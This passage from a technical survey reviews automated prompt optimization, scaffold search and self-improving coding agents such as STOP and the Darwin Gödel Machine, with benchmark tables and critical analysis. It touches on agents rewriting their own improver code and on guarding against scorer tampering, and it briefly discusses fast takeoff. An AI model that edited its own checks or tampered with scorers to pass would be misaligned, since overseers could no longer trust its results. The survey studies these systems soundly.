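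The usual alternative is to train the weights by reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) runs the same task several times, 12 in this case, and compares each score rᵢ with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

It then adjusts the weights to make the text of above-average rollouts more likely. In the version of their paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts on each of six benchmarks. GEPA got about the same number as MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO. Besides HotpotQA, IFBench and AIME, the benchmarks were HoVer (finding all the articles needed to check a claim), PUPA (using an outside model without revealing personal details to it) and LiveBench-Math. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

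| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

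GEPA beat GRPO on five benchmarks and scored 5.9 points higher on average, but most of that margin comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. GRPO won on AIME by six points. GRPO's runs on these pipelines trained only a small set of added weights, although a separate test that trained all the weights on a shorter HoVer pipeline showed a similar gap.

The paper's headline claim is that GEPA uses up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure is based only on the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best IFBench prompt, which beat the starting prompt by less than two points. GEPA's total rollout budget was 3 to 13 times smaller.

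GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 was 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 mini. The paper's summary gives a margin of over 10% and uses AIME as the example, but MIPROv2 had lowered the AIME score by seven points. Optimizing GPT-4.1 mini with GEPA for all six benchmarks cost $86.

### Why words can replace rollouts

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. If all 12 attempts at a task fail, each one's reward equals the group's average, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. The trace of a single failure may show that the second search repeated the first, and a proposer with prior knowledge of how searching works can turn this into a general rule. The rule can take effect on the next rollout, whereas GRPO changes behavior through hundreds of small weight updates. On one benchmark, GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after six rollouts on feedback tasks, not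 counting the rollouts used for validation.

GEPA also received more information than GRPO. Its feedback listed the missing articles, while GRPO received only a number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method. TextGrad is a closer comparison because it received the same written feedback, though not broken down by step. With GPT-4.1 mini, TextGrad gained 6.1 points on average, half of GEPA's 12.2, which suggests that GEPA's search procedure matters as well as the feedback.

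The results on AIME fit this explanation. A wrong answer to a competition problem gives the evaluator little to explain, and Gao and colleagues found that different prompts work best on different AIME problems. But with only 30 test problems, each run five times, the gap between GRPO and GEPA is uncertain.

A prompt's content also affects whether it transfers to another model. Prompts that GEPA optimized on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points without further search. The gain was 27.7 points on HotpotQA but between one and three on IFBench, AIME and LiveBench-Math. Knowledge about how a pipeline works seems to transfer better than advice on how to reason, and much better than the wordings that happen to work, which single-prompt searches often find.

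### What the proposer should see

GEPA shows the proposer whichever three tasks come up, including both successes and failures. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine alternatives on five datasets, using a single prompt, a search similar to GEPA's, and Qwen3.5-9B as both proposer and executor. Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, followed by a balanced mix of failures and successes at 7.5. Most of both gains came from LiveBench-Math, where showing only failures raised the score from 34.0 to 67.7. On the other four datasets, showing only failures gained 1.5 points on average and the balanced mix gained 2.3. Each figure comes from a single search, so neither option is clearly better.

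Showing no examples was the most efficient way to produce prompts that beat their immediate parents, but the final gain was only 1.4 points, so many small local improvements can add up to very little.

Learning only from failures can also break what already worked. *ROAD* (Temyingyong, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer for teams that have failure logs but no curated dataset. One model diagnoses each failure, another turns the diagnoses into a decision tree, and a third writes the tree into the prompt. On simulated customer-service tasks, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 68.3% to 78.1% in two rounds, then fell to 72.8% in the third. Temyingyong and colleagues suggest the added rules may have constrained the model too much.

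### Exploring or validating

GEPA uses most of its rollouts to rank candidates, and these rollouts give the proposer no feedback. With 300 validation tasks on HotpotQA, each accepted candidate requires 306 rollouts, so the rollout budget covers about 21 accepted candidates.

Zhou and Cheng's two-stage search lets a revised prompt produce descendants before it has been fully validated, and fully tests 20 prompts from a pool of 100. One version chooses the prompts to validate at random, and the other uses a small neural network trained on earlier scores. They compared both versions with GEPA, which got 30 full validations. One of the two versions had the best score in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, though entering two versions gave them two chances to win. Neither version was consistently better than the other, so predicting a prompt's quality from its text and a handful of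 scores appears to be hard.

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer is an agent that decides which tasks to run, when to validate a prompt and when to return to an earlier one. It often tests a promising prompt on more training tasks before validating it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the proposer for both methods and the same number of executor calls, it beat GEPA by one to two points on AIME, GSM8K and HotpotQA. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reached 53.3 and GEPA reached 42.2, from a starting score of 35.6. Failures on these long command-line tasks leave more to investigate, which may be why the agent's freedom helped most there.

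### When no prompt can fix the problem

All the optimizers above except the last leave the order of steps alone. If a pipeline searches three times but needs five articles to check a claim, better queries may not be enough. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code as the proposer and lets it edit the pipeline as well as the prompts. After each evaluation, one agent traces the failures to the steps where they began and judges whether a prompt edit could fix them. A separate agent checks each proposed change for leaked data and tampering with the scorer. FAPO tries prompt edits first, and changes settings or steps only when the first agent attributes the failures to the pipeline itself.

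In a HotpotQA run with GPT-4.1 mini, the diagnosis found 17 wrong answers, 13 overly wordy answers and 8 refusals among the failures. An instruction to be brief raised the validation score from 39.2 to 65.7, and a rule to always answer then raised it to 70.3. The scorer accepts only exact matches, so the first edit mostly taught the model what form of answer gets credit. The same fix may explain much of the gain in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, where MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA each raised this model's HotpotQA score from 38 to between 58 and 69.

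FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks and three executors, and its lead averaged 14.1 points over all 18. Nearly 80% of that advantage came from the six comparisons on HoVer and IFBench, where FAPO changed the pipeline and GEPA could not. FAPO led those six by an average of 33.8 points. In the other twelve, FAPO edited only prompts. It won nine of them, lost three, all on AIME, and led by 4.3 points on average.

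On HoVer, FAPO added one or two more searches, so checking each claim took more computation. On IFBench, it added ordinary code that forces the output to obey the constraints. This is sensible engineering, but the score no longer measures how well the model follows instructions. FAPO didn't find such fixes in every run. With Gemma 3 12B on IFBench, it averaged 62.3 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28.8. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the spread on these benchmarks mainly to whether a run discovered a structural change.

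### What stays fixed

GEPA improves a pipeline's prompts but not the optimizer itself. In every round, the proposer gets the same instruction to collect task-specific facts and any strategy that might generalize. The rotation through the steps, the batches of three, the acceptance test and the selection rule are also fixed in advance. TextGrad likewise uses the same requests for criticism and revision in every application. FAPO can add steps to a pipeline, but its rules for diagnosing failures don't change as it runs, and a human-written playbook limits what it may edit.

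Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested a version of MIPRO that tunes the proposer, for instance by adjusting its randomness or deciding whether it sees a summary of the data. This version did better than ordinary instruction-only MIPRO on two of three tasks and slightly worse on the third. But it could only adjust settings that people had listed in advance.

Most optimizers also start from nothing on each new task. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Liang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that instead stores successful strategies and common errors and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. Across six tasks, it had the best average accuracy of the methods compared and cost about 57% less than TextGrad. Earlier work does make later work cheaper in this system, but the system doesn't change the procedures people designed for writing, merging and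 retrieving the lessons.

Li and colleagues' agent also keeps a file of lessons. It has the most freedom because it sets its own search strategy, which it can revise during a run, but it can't rewrite its tools or the code that runs it.

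## Searching over whole agent designs and scaffold code

FAPO's largest gains came where it could change a pipeline's steps as well as its prompts. Other systems go further and let the proposer edit all the code around the model, including its tools, memory, retries, control flow and final checks. Control code can block an agent from repeating a failed command, while the model may ignore the same rule in a prompt.

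Prompt engineering changes the instructions, and context engineering changes the evidence the model gets. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) defines scaffold engineering more broadly, to include tool definitions, permission levels, test environments and the points where a human has to approve an action. The extra freedom makes the search harder, because a new line of code can crash the agent and a choice about what to store in memory may have no effect until many steps later.

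### Two forerunners from 2024

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) proposed searching over agents written as code in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. They argued that a programming language can express any possible agent, that models already know how to program, and that people can read the result. In their method, Meta Agent Search, the proposer writes one function that takes a task and returns an answer. It describes an idea, codes it, checks twice that the design is new, and gets up to five attempts to fix errors. Each agent and its score go into an archive, which the proposer reads before designing the next agent.

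Hu and colleagues tested this on small puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver must infer the rule that transforms colored grids. GPT-4 designed agents that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 over 25 rounds, with 20 puzzles for searching and 60 for testing. The best agent combined three ideas about feedback that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well immediately. A search that kept only the current best agent would probably have lost them. On other benchmarks, the discovered agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4% in mathematics.

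AFlow, from the same year, uses a tree search to find good ways of connecting a fixed set of operations. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessFlow*, point out that AFlow's proposer is a single model call working from a summary of past changes, and that AFlow leaves the agent's main loop, memory and tool interfaces unchanged. AFlow was tested on question answering, mathematics and writing short programs, where an agent has little need for those parts.

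### Meta-Harness and its file store

Meta-Harness, a system Lee and colleagues published in March 2026, follows the basic loop closely. Its proposer is Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The proposer has a file store with a folder for each earlier scaffold, containing its code, scores and traces. It works out why earlier candidates failed, then writes a new scaffold as a single Python file, either by editing an old one or starting from scratch.

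No rule determines which scaffold the proposer should build on. In a search on TerminalBench-2, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round, split about equally between code and traces. People still write and tune by hand the instructions that tell it where to find things and what it may not change. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions helped the search more than adding rounds or candidates.

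The traces made the biggest difference. In one experiment, the executor, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, had to classify texts after seeing labeled examples one at a time. Every method had the same proposer model and the same number of candidates to evaluate. These are the search-set scores:

| Method | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| Independent attempts, with no search | 34.0 | 44.2 |
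| Meta-Harness with code and scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Meta-Harness with summaries added | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Meta-Harness with full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Without the traces, Meta-Harness did no better than repeatedly asking for a new scaffold and keeping the best.

The chosen scaffold scored 48.6 on held-out texts, compared with 40.9 for ACE, the best hand-designed scaffold, which added more than four times as much text to the prompt. Most of the gain came from one of the three datasets, predicting criminal charges from Chinese case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29 to 45. The chosen scaffold also averaged 73.1 on nine datasets not used in the search, compared with 70.2 for ACE.

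For the olympiad problems, the proposer designed a way to retrieve similar solved problems from a collection of more than 500,000. This raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, but ordinary keyword search raised it by 3.4. On TerminalBench-2, the final scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built scaffold it extended. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, the final scaffold scored 37.6%, about two points above the best competitor. Both of Meta-Harness's TerminalBench-2 scores were measured on the same tasks used in the search.

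The log of one TerminalBench-2 search shows how hard it was to find even a simple improvement. The starting scaffold scored 64.4% in that run. The first two candidates each fixed a plausible bug but also added an instruction for the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer concluded that this instruction had made the agent delete things it still needed. Without the instruction, the bug fixes scored 63.3%. Three more changes also lowered the score.

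The seventh candidate left the existing code unchanged and only added a list of the computer's files, programming languages and package managers to the first prompt. It became the best candidate of the run. The addition takes about 80 lines of code and saves the two to four turns that an agent usually spends finding this information.

### Edits that come with predictions

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, make the proposer say in advance what each edit should do. Their system, AHE, stores seven kinds of component in separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), reusable skills, settings for helper agents, and long-term memory. A round goes as follows:

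1. The executor attempts every task at least twice.
2. The program compares the results with the predictions from the previous round and undoes edits that didn't work.
3. A debugging agent reads the traces and writes a report on each task and an overview of them all.
4. The proposer edits the files. For each edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break.

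The proposer can't change the scoring program, the model or its reasoning budget, which rules out the easiest ways to cheat.

AHE started from an agent with a single tool for running commands. It raised GPT-5.4's score on TerminalBench-2 from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds over about 32 hours. OpenAI's hand-built Codex scaffold scored 71.9%. Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and for the reported scores. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) lists several other systems evaluated this way.

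The evidence that the gain carries over to new tasks is weak. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software, the new scaffold scored 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two bugs. The new scaffold did use 12% less text. Three models from other families gained 5.1 to 10.1 points from the new scaffold, but those tests used the original 89 tasks.

When Lin and colleagues tested the components separately, the new tools, middleware and memory each raised the score, but the new system prompt lowered it. The useful edits interfered with one another, so their combined gain was less than the sum of their separate gains. The proposer was fairly good at predicting which tasks an edit would fix, but poor at predicting which ones it would break.

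### HarnessFlow's search tree

HarnessFlow (November 2026) keeps a coding agent as proposer but takes away its choice of which scaffold to work on. It arranges all candidates in a tree, in which each scaffold is the child of the one it modifies. Before each attempt, the program takes the five highest-scoring scaffolds and picks scaffold i with probability

π(i) = 0.65 · exp(qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/τ) + 0.35 · (1 + dᵢ)⁻¹ / Σⱼ (1 + dⱼ)⁻¹

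where qᵢ is its search-set score, dᵢ is the number of children it already has, and τ is roughly the size of the random error in a score. The first part favors high scores and the second favors scaffolds that the search has neglected. Suppose only two scaffolds are left, A with a score of 0.70 and four children, and B with 0.68 and none. If τ is 0.02, the program picks A 53% of the time and B 47%. A's small lead could easily be luck, so B gets nearly as many chances.

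Hong and colleagues ran 15 attempts on each of six benchmarks, with GPT-5.5 as the proposer and GPT-5.4-mini as the executor. They searched on about 100 tasks per benchmark and tested on about 200 others, running each task five times.

| Benchmark | Initial scaffold | Codex | Meta-Harness | HarnessFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench (customer service) | 64.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 81.8 |
| AppWorld (operating simulated apps) | 72.0 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
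| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.8 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (document research) | 72.4 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 67.1 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 28.3 | 30.2 | 30.1 | 32.5 |
| Average | 58.6 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

The average gain was 10.89 points over the initial scaffolds, which were the simple reference agents that come with the benchmarks. Switching to Codex without any search would have gained 6.2 points. HarnessFlow beat Meta-Harness by 3.95 points with the same proposer and number of attempts.

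The gains were smaller on the separate test tasks than on the search set. On SWE-bench Verified, the search-set score rose by 11.6 points and the test score by 8.3. On TAU2-bench, the gains were about 22 and 18 points. Most of each gain was therefore real for this executor and kind of task, but the search-set scores alone would have overstated it by three or four points.

It is less certain that the tree caused the lead over Meta-Harness. HarnessFlow's proposer also had a library of 21 ready-made components, and removing the library lowered the average on three benchmarks from 65.0 to 63.4. Using only the first or only the second part of the formula lowered scores by more than five points on a different set of three benchmarks. But the error ranges come from running a finished scaffold five times, not from repeating the search, which might have found different edits.

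HarnessFlow helped weaker executors more. Across TAU2-bench, AppWorld and WebShop, it added 16.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 9.4 for the full GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini in its optimized scaffold outscored GPT-5.4 in the initial one, 77.4 to 74.2, but only because of WebShop.

A search with 15 attempts takes about 8,000 rollouts per benchmark. At the prices Hong and colleagues report for SWE-bench Verified, those rollouts would cost roughly $1,400, not counting the proposer. This is expensive compared with GEPA's $86 for six benchmarks, but far cheaper than training a leading model.

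### Self-Harness

In Meta-Harness and HarnessFlow, the proposer is usually stronger than the executor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, use one model for both. The June 2026 system has three stages:

1. Weakness mining. The model attempts the tasks in the current scaffold. The system groups the failures by the reason the grader rejected the result, the behavior behind it, and how that behavior contributed. Two agents may both run out of time, for example, one because it was waiting for a download and the other because it kept repeating a command. They need different fixes, so they go into different groups.
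2. Proposal. The same model, running in the current scaffold, reads the groups and writes several small edits. Each has to address one kind of failure and leave everything else alone.
3. Regression tests. The system tests each edit on the tasks whose failures the model read about and on a second set that the model never sees. It accepts the edit if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither, and then merges all accepted edits into the next scaffold.

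The starting scaffold had only a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands. The overall pass rates rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench-2 (64 tasks) | 42.2 → 53.9 | 18.0 → 36.7 | 46.1 → 57.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 46.0 → 52.5 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 52.0 → 55.5 |
| AppWorld (180 tasks) | 48.6 → 58.9 | 22.5 → 52.2 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

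The second set, which Zhang and colleagues call held-out, is in effect part of the search set because they use its scores to choose which edits to keep. An edit with no effect would also pass the acceptance rule at least a quarter of the time, because chance alone moves each set's count up about as often as down.

The smallest gain could be luck, since GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on the second set for SWE-bench Verified is one more success in 66 attempts. GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on the second set for AppWorld, over 180 attempts, is too large to be luck. Gains measured on single attempts may still overstate the benefit, since Kim and colleagues found in their own tests that such gains shrink when the agent gets many attempts at each task.

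### What the accepted edits contain

GLM-5's 40-point gain on AppWorld came from a scaffold with two new rules. The agent had to read every page of a list of records before changing anything, and it could return an answer only when the task was a request for information. In one task involving the payment app Venmo, the original agent read only the first page of transactions and then wrote an unnecessary reply. The new agent read all the pages, updated all 12 records and returned nothing, as the task required.

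Many other accepted edits are about as simple:

| Executor and benchmark | Accepted edit | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, TerminalBench-2 | Create the required output file early, and change course after 50 tool messages | The agent explored until it ran out of time |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench-2 | Never repeat a failed command unchanged | The agent got stuck in loops |
| GLM-5, TerminalBench-2 | Make changes to system settings permanent | Newly installed tools were missing in the next command session |
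| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Verified | Check that the code has changed before submitting | The agent submitted empty patches |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | Search the project's history and look up functions by name | The agent missed relevant code |

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes such edits as "software-engineering hygiene", meaning work such as parsing, retries and tool-call routing. It adds that scaffold edits rarely produce domain-specific reasoning that the model couldn't have produced under any prompt. The first observation fits most of these examples, though it isn't based on a count of edits. The second is close to true by definition, because any reasoning a frozen model produces is reasoning it can produce under some prompt.

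A scaffold can still add abilities that the model lacks. In the team's experiment on Chinese criminal charges, the proposer built a conventional text classifier into the scaffold, and accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0%. Some of that gain came from the classifier rather than the language model.

Another experiment by Hebbar and colleagues shows that a loop can stop improving well below the best score it could reach. The task was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity. Scaffold edits raised the score to 0.241 and then stopped helping. After the system began training the executor's weights, the model added two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones, and the score rose to 0.289. They attribute this gain to knowledge that scaffold edits can't reach. But the two lines are ordinary code that a scaffold could have contained from the start, and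 the proposer had failed to generate them.

Some accepted edits are more inventive. In one text classifier that Meta-Harness found, the model first guesses a label. The scaffold then retrieves five examples that support the guess and five similar ones with other labels, and the model makes its final decision. *HarnessTTT* (2026) describes a scaffold for packing 26 circles as efficiently as possible. The loop first added a program that checks whether a layout is valid. It rejected every proposal in the next four rounds, then added a written guide to using the checker, and later a step that repairs bad layouts. A human engineer might choose roughly the same order.

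These edits are routine, but it was hard to know in advance which ones would help. Opus 4.6 wrote six sensible-looking changes for TerminalBench-2 before it found one that helped, and the three models in the Self-Harness experiments needed different fixes for the same benchmark. Much of the loop's value comes from testing many ordinary ideas cheaply. However, each fault needs fixing only once, so a loop that mainly removes faults should produce a one-time improvement unless it also gets better at finding subtler faults.

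### Whose improvement is it?

Ren and colleagues count a change as self-improvement only if the system's own activity produces it and the change lasts beyond the current task. In the strictest version, the improver is itself part of the scaffold. In simplified notation, let s be the evidence from past rollouts. Then

outside proposer: H′ = P(H, s)

self-proposer: H′ = I_H(H, s)

where the subscript in I_H means that the improver runs inside the scaffold H that it is editing. The systems differ a lot on this point:

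| System | Proposer | Executor | Does the proposer run inside the edited scaffold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, on ARC | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | No |
| Meta-Harness, text classification | Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | No |
| Meta-Harness, TerminalBench-2 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5 | No |
| AHE | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | No |
| HarnessFlow, main tests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | No |
| SIA | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | No |
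| Self-Harness | Same as executor | MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B or GLM-5 | Yes |

When a strong model writes the scaffold for a weaker one, part of the gain may come from knowledge the stronger model put into the code. This helps anyone who wants good results from a cheap model, but it can't help the strongest model available, which has no better model to learn from. HarnessFlow's results don't show how much GPT-5.4-mini could have gained from its own proposals, because GPT-5.5 wrote all the edits. Lee and colleagues likewise used only one proposer.

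AHE avoids this problem, although Zhang and colleagues group it with systems in which a stronger agent improves a weaker one. GPT-5.4 filled all three of its roles, so the gain didn't come from a better model. The same is true of Meta-Harness when Opus 4.6 was the executor. But in both cases the proposer worked in a separate scaffold that the edits didn't change.

Only Self-Harness is self-improvement in the strict sense. It shows that even fairly weak models can find useful fixes for their own scaffolds: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B more than doubled its score on all three benchmarks. Because the proposer runs in the edited scaffold, an accepted edit could also improve later proposals, but there is little sign that this happened. The edits were about output files, failed commands and pages of records, and the experiments measured task scores, not the quality of later proposals. The rules for grouping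 failures and accepting edits stayed fixed, unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a coding agent rewrites the code it uses to make further changes to itself.

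## Agents that rewrite the code that improves them

A coding agent that edits its own code can get better at benchmark tasks or at improving itself, and only the second can lead to compounding gains. An agent that learns to rerun failing tests will fix more bugs, but it may be no better at deciding what to change about itself next.

A direct way to tell the two apart is to give an early improver and a late one the same starting program and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Only two of the systems below come with such a test.

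### STOP and the improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote their improver as a short Python program. It takes a utility function u, which scores solutions, an existing solution s and a language model L, and it returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The starting improver asks the model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also take the place of s. It then needs a score of its own, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility:

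û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks

An improver has a high meta-utility if it turns poor solutions into good ones. In round t, the current improver works on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

This goes further than Promptbreeder, which could reword its instructions for changing prompts but could not touch the program around them.

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the solution is a program that predicts the correct labels of new strings. The prompts for improving the improver contained a placeholder instead of the puzzle, so the model couldn't tune the improver to the puzzle directly.

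With GPT-4, the average score on new instances of the puzzle rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use well-known search methods, most often beam search, but also genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, produced in four rounds, and tried it on five other tasks without further changes:

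| Task | Starting improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| String distance puzzle | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Splitting a network (maxcut) | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 59.3 | 81.7 |

This tests the ability to produce improvements, because both improvers used the same model and started from the same solutions. But the starting improver was very simple, so it was easy to beat. On the original puzzle, the starting improver scored about 61%, while a hand-written loop that kept working on the best solution so far scored 64.2%.

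With weaker models, the loop reduced average performance. This happened with both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model, and only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and the mistakes did more damage when the improver was applied to its own code. For example, one kind of improver replaced random strings in a few lines of code, which rarely damaged a short puzzle solution but did damage the much longer improver. When most proposals were harmful, an improver that returned its input unchanged could score best, which stopped all progress. Mixtral's performance declined more slowly because many of its edits, such as better documentation, were harmless.

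### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. In their survey, Ren and colleagues treat it as the theoretical upper limit of self-improvement. In practice, nobody can prove that giving a language model a new search tool will help it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a benchmark test.

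The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each iteration produces a new agent:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent implements the feature in its own code, which creates a child.
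4. The program tests the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, the top candidates get another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Parents with high scores and few children have the best chance of selection. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, use a similar rule and give its formula. An agent's weight in the draw is

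w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents, and n is the number of working children it already has. Suppose m is 0.50. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.40 and has no children gets 0.27, so the program picks it almost three times as often. Even an agent at 0.20 with no children gets 0.05.

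Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The final agent's ancestors included two agents, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents, so the archive mattered here as it did in Meta Agent Search.

The DGM also ran on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the exercises and Claude still writing the edits. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, most of which the search never used. The SWE-bench figure comes only from tasks that guided the search.

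The useful edits were ordinary software engineering. The agent could now view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage instead of the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best, which uses more computation per task.

Many of these edits helped in other settings. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that had evolved there. The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well, scoring only 24.5% on SWE-bench. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

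### Did the DGM get better at improving itself?

The best evidence comes from an ablation in which the starting agent wrote every edit, while its descendants only did the benchmark tasks. Scores rose early in the run, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full DGM did better on both benchmarks. Removing the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest working version, also worsened results.

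If a fixed improver stalls where an evolving one continues, the evolving one has probably become better at making edits, plausibly because it has better file tools. An agent that has to rewrite an entire file to change one line will struggle as its own code grows. A better editing tool avoids this problem, which would make the agent a better improver, but this gain happens only once.

Zhang and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of whole runs but never gave an early and a late agent the same program to improve. They assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, since both are coding tasks. The skills overlap, but SWE-bench includes a description of each bug, while an agent improving itself has to find out what is wrong.

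The DGM is also slow. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and each iteration took roughly eight hours, with two running in parallel. Most of a fast takeoff's speed would have to come from shorter iterations or much larger gains from each one.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

A high-scoring agent can be a poor parent. Its score may come from a complicated workaround that makes its code hard to change, while a lower-scoring agent may have a clean design that later agents can build on. The DGM's selection rule can't distinguish the two until the system has run many iterations on each.

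The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which Wenyi Wang and others published later in 2025, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose agent A scores 50% but its descendants have solved 40% of their tasks, and agent B scores 45% but its descendants have solved 55%. The DGM would tend to select A as the next parent, and the HGM would select B. The HGM uses the descendants' results to estimate an agent's ability to produce improvements, so it selects directly for the ability that improvements need in order to compound.

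In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran both systems from the same starting agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The search used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Over three runs each, the DGM raised the score from 60.0% to an average of 86.7%, and the HGM to an average of 88.3%. Scores varied between runs by about as much as the two averages differed. With Qwen-3.7-Plus and one run each, the DGM scored slightly higher, at 50.0% to the HGM's 48.3%.

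In one run each with DeepSeek, the HGM cost about $30 and took 16 hours, while the DGM cost $45 and took 43 hours. Both systems made about 800 attempts at tasks, but from the reported rates, the HGM tried about 59 modifications and the DGM only 25. Selecting by descendants therefore let the search try more modifications with the same number of attempts, but it did not clearly improve the final score.

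### Hyperagents and the editable improver

Although the DGM's agent can rewrite its own tools, it can't change the hand-written prompt that a model uses to choose the next feature. This part of the improver stays fixed. The prompt includes the agent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the benchmark's hidden tests for that task, and instructions to propose one general improvement.

The DGM also relies on the benchmark being about code. Getting better at judging research papers doesn't make an agent better at editing Python. In *Hyperagents* (version of 3 November 2026), Zhang and colleagues addressed both problems by putting two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the benchmark tasks, and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. They call the combination a hyperagent and name the DGM built from hyperagents DGM-Hyperagents.

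Initially, the task agent makes only a single model call. The meta agent gets only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, along with the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left.

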